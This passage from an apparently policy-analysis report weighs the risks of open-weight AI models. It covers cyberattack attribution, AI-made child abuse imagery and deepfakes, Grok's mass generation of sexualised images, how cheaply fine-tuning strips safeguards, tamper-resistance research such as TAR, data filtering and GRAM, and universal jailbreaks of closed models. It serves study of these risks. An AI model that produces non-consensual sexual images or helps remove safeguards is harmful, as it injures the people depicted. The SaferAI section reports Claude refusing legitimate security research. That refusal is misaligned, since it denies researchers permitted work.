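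On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor description of an expensive period in which the software industry would have to change how it works. He still saw a difference between technology companies working harder to protect their customers and public infrastructure failing. He acknowledged that he is not a cybersecurity expert.

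Lambert does not name an open-weight model as the cause of any of the events he lists, and most of them were disclosures of flaws rather than attacks. A company that discloses a flaw has usually found it, or heard about it from a researcher, and is asking customers to install a fix. A surge in disclosures can therefore mean that defenders are using AI to search harder for flaws. It can still lead to more attacks, because attackers also read the disclosures and many customers are slow to install fixes. Blanco reports that Anthropic spent $20.40 to have an exploit built for one publicly listed flaw. The Binance case appears to be a real attack, but Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator because thieves have stolen large sums from cryptocurrency companies for years.

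The lack of a disaster in the weeks before October is weaker evidence for Lambert's view than he suggests. GLM-5.3 came out in August, but he draws a conclusion about what would have happened in April. Between those months, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September may have faced software that was harder to break into than it had been in the spring. If so, keeping Mythos closed could be part of the reason there was no disaster.

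Thirty-nine days is also too short to reliably detect a modest increase in attacks. Suppose there were 20 serious attacks a month on average before the release, and the model raised this to 24. Random variation alone could easily produce a month with 24 attacks. Researchers would need ten or eleven months of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even if they knew the earlier average exactly and nothing else affected the number of attacks. If the model had doubled the number to 40 a month, they would probably have noticed within the first month. The lack of an obvious change by early October is therefore evidence against a very large and immediate effect, but not against a 20% increase. Even a large effect could take longer to appear, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims often discover a break-in months later.

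Lambert says his opponents have made a prediction that events can prove wrong, and he is right to hold them to it. But most of the statements he quotes give no date or amount of damage, and "could be severe" fits almost any outcome. His own prediction has the same problem, because he did not say what would count as "fine" until critics pressed him.

### Why a private model is hard to trace

Once the developer of a closed model knows what to look for, it can search months of its records for an attacker's other victims. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines, the only such records are on those machines. The victim may find malicious code, unusual network traffic and missing files, but these don't normally show which model the attacker used.

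LameHug was easier to trace because it contacted a model during the attack and contained the model's name. An attacker who uses a model beforehand, to find a flaw or write an exploit, can send the victim only the finished code. Investigators sometimes suspect AI from the style of the code or the speed of an intrusion. These clues are weak evidence that the attacker used a model and far weaker evidence of which one. Developers train models on each other's outputs, so code from different models can look alike, and an attacker can rewrite it.

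According to Blanco, Lambert also observes that known AI-assisted attacks are mostly attributed to closed models in public information. Closed models may be responsible for most of these attacks, because they are stronger and easier to use. But their developers are also the ones who can see the misuse and who publish reports about it, so the public record would contain mostly closed models even if criminals used open ones equally often.

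The missing records aren't evidence of hidden harm either, so people who want restrictions can't assume that every unexplained attack used an open-weight model. Closed developers choose which incidents to disclose, and they have a commercial interest in how the public sees their open-weight rivals, although disclosing misuse of their own products doesn't improve their own image.

### What data would show an effect

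Researchers could learn something without identifying the model behind any single attack, for example by measuring the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack on it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a list of flaws that attackers have exploited, which provides part of the data. Researchers could run GLM-5.3 on a large sample of flaws that companies had already repaired, and divide them into those it could exploit and those it could not. If the time to first attack became shorter for the first group after 28 August 2026 but stayed the same for the second, the release would be a plausible cause.

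Closed models may be able to exploit the same flaws, so they would be another plausible cause. Researchers could partly separate the effects of open and closed models by repeating the comparison for the release dates of several of each. They would also have to account for the surge in disclosures, since attackers with more flaws to choose from may take longer to reach any particular one.

A rise in attackers' skill would be a second kind of evidence. If groups that had managed only simple fraud began carrying out long intrusions across several machines, a capable model would be one likely explanation. Companies that respond to break-ins could record the attackers' skill and the damage in a standard format, so that analysts could tell a rise in minor incidents from a rise in serious ones. Analysts would need records from before the model's release for comparison, and they still could not tell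 from an increase in skill whether the model was open.

Direct evidence is most likely to come from seized computers and from companies that rent out computing power. GLM-5.3 needs hardware that can hold at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, so many criminals would find it easier to rent machines or use a hosted copy than to buy their own. A company that hosts the model could publish reports on misuse, as closed developers do. A company that only rents out machines usually can't see what its customers ask a model, but it may be able to help police link a machine to an attack. None of this evidence would cover a well-funded group with its own hardware, such as a state intelligence service.

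Researchers could use uplift trials to estimate part of the effect before attackers revealed it. The three-group trial suggested above for biology would also work here, with ordinary hacking tools in place of the internet alone and GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model. Researchers can simulate a company's network far more cheaply than Active Site could run a biology laboratory, and nobody gets hurt if a participant succeeds. To estimate the number of attacks from the result, an analyst would still need to know how many people want to carry one out and how many of them already have a closed model that will help.

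## Sexual images made with open image models

Sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent, are the best-documented harm from released model weights. People have used open image models to make them since 2022, and investigators can count both the images and the altered models that produce them. By contrast, investigators have not yet tied a biological attack or a rise in cyberattacks to an open-weight model.

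### Imagery of child sexual abuse

In June 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology to protect children, reported in *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) that people were using open-source image models to make child sexual abuse imagery. They expected images indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon. In the offender communities they sampled, photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files that people shared. Thorn updated the analysis in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). The share was still about 1%, but 82.8% of the AI images now looked like photographs, up from 66%.

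Offenders mostly used an early version of Stable Diffusion, published in October 2022. Its training data included explicit pictures of adults, ordinary pictures of children, and real abuse images. The data came from LAION, a public index of about 5.8 billion images. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, reported that Stanford researchers had found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images in the index. Stability AI says it did not release that early version. It filtered unsafe material out of the training data for later versions, and harmful images were much harder to create with those.

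People who had the old version could keep it. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Two years after the release, Thorn found that models based on the old version were still the most popular tools for making this material among users of hidden forums devoted to child abuse.

The longest series of figures comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to remove it. The table combines the IWF's AI counts, from its *Harm without limits* (2026) and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), with total reports from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

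| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports of all kinds | 291,730 | 312,030 |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 |

The 2024 figure in the last row is calculated from the 14% increase given in Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If both years' counts cover the same kinds of material, analysts found about a third fewer still images in 2025 than in 2024, while videos went from almost none to thousands. AI material appeared in roughly one in 640 reports. It made up a larger share of videos, about 5% of the 63,682 confirmed criminal videos counted in Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. Of the AI videos, 65% fell into the most serious category under British law, compared with 43%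 of the other criminal videos.

These figures cover only the material that analysts found and could recognise, which may differ a lot from what offenders made. Some AI images are so realistic that analysts identify them as AI-generated only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. Other material never leaves private devices or encrypted networks. The true numbers are therefore probably higher, but nobody knows by how much. The IWF has an interest in the issue because it wants a role in auditing AI models, but it also acknowledges that AI material is still a small part of the total.

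Offenders have trained models on abuse images of real children, including a survivor who is now in her twenties, and used the models to make new scenes. In December 2025 one hidden forum offered 202 customised models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims. These cases contradict the argument some people make that synthetic images have no victim. Thorn says realistic fakes also make it harder for investigators to identify children who are being abused now.

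### Models made to depict real people

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic picture or video of an identifiable person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models fine-tuned to make them. On Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 variants tagged "celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. The tag was used loosely, and at least one of the people it was applied to had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

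The three Oxford researchers also examined 15,349 variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from the names and descriptions that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people. Of these, 96% depicted women, and none of the descriptions suggested that the person had consented.

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they inferred what the variants were for. About 15% of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% were tagged "nude". Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid explicit tags. The study is strong evidence that models for depicting people without their consent are plentiful and popular, and fairly good evidence that many were intended for sexual images. It can't show how many such images exist or how many people they harmed,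 because one download might produce no images or thousands, and the count excludes variants that people share privately.

The study also provides rare evidence of what a single release may have added. Stable Diffusion had been public for two years when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open model, in August 2024. Uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux variants the researchers examined on the site depicted real people. Uploads had been growing before Flux, and no one can know how fast they would have grown without it. Still, the jump is a reason to doubt that a new release always adds little when a similar open model already exists.

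### What open weights contributed

People made fake sexual pictures with photo-editing software long before 2022. Open models let people who lacked the skill or patience for editing make them too. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls the arrival of open models a "significant step-change" in misuse by people with and without technical expertise. Portnoff works for Thorn and co-wrote the 2023 study, so the two papers' judgments are not independent.

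Closed image generators appeared at about the same time as open ones. Their developers could refuse requests and block pictures, but no company can do that when a model runs on the user's own computer.

A person with an ordinary computer and a few photographs of someone can adapt a model to depict them, then easily share that variant online for anyone to use. Only 2,804 Civitai users had uploaded the celebrity variants, and one uploaded 975 of them.

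Offenders also value the lack of records. IWF analysts have seen advice on hidden forums not to use online services such as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because the provider might be able to trace users. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use these services. Saxe expects hackers to prefer private models for the same reason, but for abuse imagery the offenders' own discussions are direct evidence of this preference.

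Sites that host models keep some control after the developer has lost it. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants there for photorealistic pictures of minors. But Civitai hosted almost 1,900 of the deepfake variants they labelled, while Hugging Face, whose rules forbid publishing content about people without their consent, hosted fewer than 200. Governments have also begun to target users. A bill before the British Parliament in March 2026 would have made it a crime to make, possess or supply an image generator for child abuse material.

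### Grok

Grok, a closed system, provides the strongest evidence against blaming open weights alone. Users of the social network X can post a photograph and ask Grok's public account to change it. At the end of December 2025, they began asking it in huge numbers to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

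They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, used a broader definition that included people in swimwear. It put the figure at 65%, or about three million images of men, women and children, including more than 23,000 of children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of a separate sample of over 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire. The estimates differ mainly because they use different definitions.

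Comparing the millions of Grok images with the 14.9 million downloads on Civitai doesn't show which source is worse, because each download is a copy of a tool that can make any number of pictures. Many of Grok's images were also milder than the material in the IWF's figures, although the IWF found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

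xAI was able to change the system for everyone at once. On 8 January it limited image creation on X to paying users, and the volume fell sharply. A week later, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported, it stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The public account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

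The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Reuters reporters also gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the subject had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, a drop that could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama chatbot refused the same or nearly the same requests.

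So xAI had the means to prevent most of this abuse, as its competitors did, but used them late and incompletely. Keeping weights private lets a company intervene but doesn't guarantee that it will. It also gives regulators a company to pursue. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. The British regulator Ofcom opened its own that month and by October was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Regulators can press the developer of an open model to filter its next version and press hosts to remove the old one, but neither step would disable copies that people have already downloaded.

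### How far the case carries over

People can accept that open image models have done serious harm and still support the release of language models, because how much a model adds to a harm depends on what else the harm requires. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, judged the marginal risk to be much greater for non-consensual sexual images than for tools that find software flaws. Meta, Mistral and Stability AI, which have all published weights, joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others in committing to principles for preventing AI-made child abuse imagery.

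An image model produces the abusive picture itself, and the user needs no special skill or equipment. A person planning a biological attack gets only advice from a model, and in Active Site's trial, novices with that advice were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. The number of people who misuse image models is therefore a poor guide to how many could misuse a language model to make a virus. Cyberattacks fall in between, since a model can write a working exploit but the attacker still has to use it against someone.

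Image abuse is also common enough to measure. The rise from 193 to 491 reports is far too large to be random variation, though better detection could explain part of it. Image files sometimes record which model made them, and offenders discuss their tools, so investigators can often connect the harm to open models, which they can't do for most cyberattacks. Biological attacks are too rare to measure this way. A decade without one would be likely even if a release had tripled the risk.

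Some of the ways people misused image models don't depend on the kind of harm. Offenders kept using an old version after its successors became safer, a few people altered models for many others to use, and those with the most to hide chose tools that left no records with a provider. There is no obvious reason why people who misuse language models would behave differently, if the models are useful enough to them.

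Because image abuse was frequent, people also had a chance to respond to it. After seeing real cases, developers filtered training data, hosts blocked some uploads and legislators drafted new offences. These measures came too late for the existing victims but may have spared others. A government that plans to wait for demonstrated harm before responding to biological misuse would be relying on the first attack being small.

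## Whether safeguards survive once weights are public

Stability AI filtered unsafe pictures out of the training data for later versions of Stable Diffusion, and many offenders responded by staying with the old version. They could easily switch off a filter that screened a model's output, but it was much harder to train a newer model to produce what had been left out of its training data. Safeguards on language models also differ in how hard they are to remove. Some disappear as soon as the developer publishes the weights, others last until someone retrains the model, and a few experimental ones have held up against a fair amount of retraining. In the formula above, s is the share of a model's added help that safeguards still block after release. For today's open-weight models, the evidence indicates that s is close to zero against anyone with modest technical skill.

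### What people lose or remove

Filters and monitoring are the first safeguards lost when weights become public. As The Next Web points out, Z.ai can guard the copy of GLM-5.2 that it hosts but not the copies that other people run. Some developers publish filters for others to use, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A school could install it to stop pupils from misusing an open model, but a criminal would run the model without it.

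A model's refusals are part of its weights, but teaching it to refuse leaves most of its knowledge in place. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests of more than 30 systems, found that basic techniques can remove refusals cheaply. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps (each one an adjustment of the weights, usually after a small batch of examples) may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Large models cost more to alter, but a small criminal group could still afford the $4,400 Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3, whose altered version complied every time.

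Most people don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because even an amateur can usually find a model with them already removed. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper put the number of public models that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards at about 7,000. The count doesn't show how many people use these models or what for.

Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Companies often fine-tune models on their own documents, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless material made a model more likely to help with harmful requests.

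A good score on a jailbreaking test therefore gives little assurance that safeguards will hold once the weights are public. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI tried only attacks that rely on the wording of a request, and it warned that people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards no matter how well the model resists such attacks. The score is more relevant to a company that hosts the model for others, since its customers can't alter the weights.

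### Trying to make a finished model resist retraining

Researchers have tried to solve this by training models to resist further training. One approach, unlearning, is meant to suppress a finished model's knowledge of a subject so that the model can't provide it even if it stops refusing. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

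In 2024 Tamirisa and co-authors proposed a more ambitious method, TAR. During training, it simulates attempts to tamper with the model and adjusts the weights to make those attempts fail, in the hope that real ones will fail too. Qi and co-authors tested it the same year, and Che and co-authors in 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that both teams found that TAR struggled to withstand fine-tuning. TAR also made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

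Other methods have had similar trouble. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while in other researchers' tests the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps. With 16 examples per step, several hundred steps use several thousand examples, so the two ranges overlap. But inventors usually train and test their defences against a narrow range of attacks, so someone else can succeed by choosing different examples or changing the weights faster or slower.

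O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these methods are applied too late. By the end of its main training, a model has stored the dangerous knowledge throughout its weights, and later training tends to hide it without erasing it, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back.

Many of these judgments come from overlapping groups of researchers. Stephen Casper co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* and the survey of open problems, and contributed to the safety report's update. But the UK AI Security Institute also reports limited progress in defending open-weight models, and Anthropic's experience with GLM-5.3 fits that conclusion.

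### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, tried changing what the model learns in the first place by filtering its pretraining data. EleutherAI is a research group that publishes open models, so it has some interest in showing that such models can be safe.

They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. One model received all the text. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program in the final stage to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took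 less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall.

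The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models still had much less of that knowledge than the unfiltered one, and they withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best earlier methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but added no knowledge of dangerous biology to the filtered models.

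The filtered models did worse against an attack that altered their internal calculations as they answered. The attack raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but did not work on the harder version of the test, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect the models had become better at guessing without recovering the knowledge.

Even after a tenfold increase, the 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the text the models originally learned from, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think suitable text may be harder to get. The organisations that created the WMDP questions and accompanying documents spent more than $200,000 on them, and collecting truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need. The difficulty of getting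 it would probably stop an amateur but not a state weapons programme, which already employs the experts. If anyone posted a version of the model with the knowledge restored, amateurs could download it.

The more immediate weakness is that a model can use facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. Many models can now search the web, so the user may not have to find the document.

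O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model. That is a good answer when the person needs a single fact, but less so when a beginner can't tell which of twenty papers matters or what to do with it. A model without background knowledge might also choose badly among the papers, much as people search less effectively outside their own field. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this in large models.

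The researchers also tried teaching their models false information about dangerous biology, hoping to make the correct version harder to learn. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect the invented documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

Casper and colleagues cite the worst-case study of gpt-oss as evidence that one filtering method was ineffective on that model. Developers rarely publish how much text they remove or how they choose it, so outsiders can't easily tell why some attempts succeed and others fail. The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff contributed to *Deep Ignorance*, still considers it unclear how well filtering will work in practice.

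### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

Filtering training data seems to work best when a harmful task depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. Much of dangerous virology depends on such facts. Few web pages explain which changes make a particular virus spread more easily, and a model trained without those pages is unlikely to work them out from unrelated text.

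Filtering training data works less well on general behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic and other harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because a model needs no special knowledge to insult someone or agree to a bad request, and may need to have seen such behaviour to recognise and avoid it. According to Casper and colleagues, the effect of filtering also appears to last better when a whole field of science or engineering is removed than when only a niche topic within one is.

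Hacking is difficult to filter out of training data for a different reason. To break into a program, an attacker has to understand how it handles memory, what it does with unexpected input and where its author made a mistake. A programmer needs the same understanding to fix the program. A developer could remove articles about attacks and published exploits, but the model would still learn much of the skill from ordinary code. Removing the ordinary code as well would ruin the model for programming, one of its most valuable uses.

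Models also learn to hack by practising, as GLM-5.3 did, and filtering documents would not have prevented that. Z.ai could have left out the hacking practice, but practice at finding and fixing ordinary bugs probably teaches some of the same skills. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skill among the field's unsolved problems. Filtering is therefore most promising for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could kill the most people, and least promising for cyberattacks, where open-weight models have recently improved most visibly.

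### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including people who develop vaccines. A developer that wanted to publish a filtered model and offer a complete one to vetted laboratories would have to train two models, which is extremely expensive at the largest sizes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both models from one training run. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic.

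Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. On ordinary text, training updates the model's general weights as usual. On text about virology, for example, training always updates the virology modules but updates the general weights only some of the time (about half in the main experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in the virology modules. Before an open release, the developer could delete the modules for dangerous subjects from the public copy and keep the complete model for gated access.

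Roland and colleagues first tried this on children's stories, using a model with 26 million weights. They measured how well the model predicted the text of a story and compared it with an ordinary model at different stages of training. After they deleted the module for stories about deadlines, their model predicted such stories about as well as the ordinary model had after 61% of its training. For a model trained without deadline stories, the figure was 65%, so deleting the module was about as effective as filtering those stories out of the training data.

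Both percentages are high because stories have a lot in common, so a model can learn most of what it needs for one kind from the others. Hacking is hard to separate from programming for the same reason, although the overlap there may be larger or smaller.

A more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on web pages, scientific papers and code. It had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as thoroughly as filtering the training data did, and had little effect on the model's other abilities. When some of the sensitive text was unlabelled, GRAM removed the subject far better than filtering. This matters because no filter finds every dangerous document in a collection of billions.

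The cybersecurity experiment treated research papers about security as the sensitive material and left ordinary code in the general training data. It showed only that the model became worse at predicting security papers, and did not test whether the model could still find a flaw in a program.

Roland and colleagues also tried to restore what they had deleted, but much less persistently than O'Brien and colleagues.

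| | Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | Modules in GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 6.9 billion weights | 5 billion weights |
| Text used to restore the knowledge | 305 million tokens | About 0.5 million tokens |
| Measure of knowledge | Answers to biology questions | Predicting the next piece of text |

GRAM resisted about as well as filtering in this test and much better than unlearning. But an attacker could easily use 600 times as much text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Roland and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker would recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models. More encouragingly, the difference between having a module and not having it grew as they increased the model's size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but GLM-5.2 is about 150 times larger than the largest model they tried.

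AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* promotes GRAM as an answer to the problem of open weights and notes that Amodei had called attention to it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is more cautious and calls the results preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

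*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects to modular methods in general because withholding some of the weights undermines the purpose of an open release. It adds that delivering the withheld weights securely to authorised users becomes impractical as models grow and developers create more levels of access. The first objection is strongest for researchers who want to study the complete model, whereas a company that needs a model to summarise contracts loses little if the model's knowledge of virology is withheld.

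A developer could instead publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, so users have to connect to run it. The developer could then monitor use and revoke access. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody knows how much harder this becomes for large ones. The constant exchange of data also slows the model down. Since users can't run the whole model themselves, Casper and colleagues regard this as a possible step before an open release rather than a form of one.

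### How well closed models' safeguards hold

Losing safeguards matters less if the ones on closed models don't work either. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

These jailbreaks have become much harder to find in some systems. The institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and the institute thinks a novice would need far longer. Two models are too few to establish a trend. The institute links such progress to extra layers of protection that several companies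 had added, including real-time monitoring and faster fixes.

The improvement has been uneven. Companies protect biology more heavily than most subjects, and the institute often found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects. Simple, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent closed models, which took about as little time to defeat as open-weight models. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The effort a company put into its defences seemed to matter more than the model's capability.

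Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, The Next Web reported. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries to slip malicious instructions to a model succeeded about half the time. Model developers supplied this figure, which had been falling slightly.

Models also vary widely in safety before anyone tampers with them, and whether they are open explains only part of the variation. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested AI agents in automatically generated scenarios and measured how often attacks made them behave unsafely. The rate was below 10% for two Claude models and highest for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. But GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, did better than several closed models, and only the Claude family was safer overall.

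In 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 and two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the other two in ability, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2's safeguards failed on these tasks without anyone modifying the model, so an attacker would not have needed to remove them to get help.

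Claude's refusals also have a drawback, because SaferAI was doing legitimate research and Claude would presumably also refuse security workers with equally good reasons for asking.

The protection lost by releasing a model's weights therefore depends on which closed model an attacker would otherwise use. The release removes a serious obstacle for someone who wants help with a biological weapon if the alternative is one of the best-defended closed models. It removes a smaller obstacle for a person seeking help with hacking who can jailbreak a poorly defended closed model of similar ability.

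The developer of a closed model can notice attempts to get around its safeguards, even if they eventually succeed. An attacker who spends seven hours looking for a jailbreak sends the developer suspicious requests the whole time, while someone with the weights can keep trying without anyone noticing. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It values them mainly because strong protection on the most capable models can delay misuse while society prepares. Toner's argument is also based on this delay.

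### What would count as proof

Developers of open-weight models seldom test whether their safeguards last. Paskov and colleagues' May 2026 review for RAND found that only one of 37 model families met all four proposed standards. They trace the problem to evaluation methods that were largely designed for closed models and don't account for what people can do with the weights. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harm before release. Axios reported that Z.ai spent two weeks testing and strengthening GLM-5.3's protections before publishing the weights, but Anthropic still removed those protections on its first attempt.

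To show that a safeguard is durable, a developer should give the weights to outside experts and let them choose their own attacks. The history of TAR is a good reason not to rely on the inventor's own tests. The experts should try more than fine-tuning, because people can also weaken a model's safeguards by compressing it or merging it with another model. Researchers have rarely tested defences against these methods. The experts should also test the model while it can search the web and read documents, because filtering is known to fail under those conditions.

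The experts should report how much money, skilled labour and hard-to-find text they needed to succeed. The number of training steps does little to help a government decide whether a terrorist group could do the same. The experts should also compare these requirements with the attacker's alternatives. An attacker won't spend $200,000 restoring a filtered model's knowledge if an equally capable unfiltered model is free. Even an excellent safeguard on one model therefore reduces the overall danger only if attackers can't get the same help from another.

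Knowledge tests aren't enough either, because they are a poor guide to success in the laboratory. An uplift trial could include a group that uses the protected model after experts have done their best to break its safeguards. If this group did about as well as people with only the internet, and clearly worse than people with an unprotected version, the safeguards would be blocking most of the help that matters.

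Researchers would also have to repeat the tests on much larger models. A larger model might need fewer examples to relearn a subject, or might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that a filter let through. GRAM's results on models of up to 5 billion weights suggest that the protection grows with size, but nobody has publicly tried it on a model as large as GLM-5.2.

If a team of experts fails to break a safeguard, someone else may still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks set only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Published weights also stay available for years while methods of attack improve. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by removing knowledge of a harmless subject from a large model, as Roland and colleagues did with Lisp, then publishing the weights and offering a substantial prize to anyone who restored it cheaply.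 Nobody would be hurt if the safeguard failed. If it lasted a year or two, the developer would have much better grounds for using the same method on biology, though it would still have to check that biology is as easy to separate from the model's other knowledge.

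## How soon the same capabilities appear elsewhere

Keeping a model's weights private delays misuse only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Researchers estimate this delay, T in the formula above, from the lag between closed and open-weight models. Most measurements in 2026 were between three and seven months. The measured lag depends heavily on the test, and it does not always equal the delay that one developer gains by withholding its weights.

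### How researchers measure lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 when it came out in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level.

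The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60. The method measures how old the abilities of open-weight models are, but not how long those models will take to match Fable 5.

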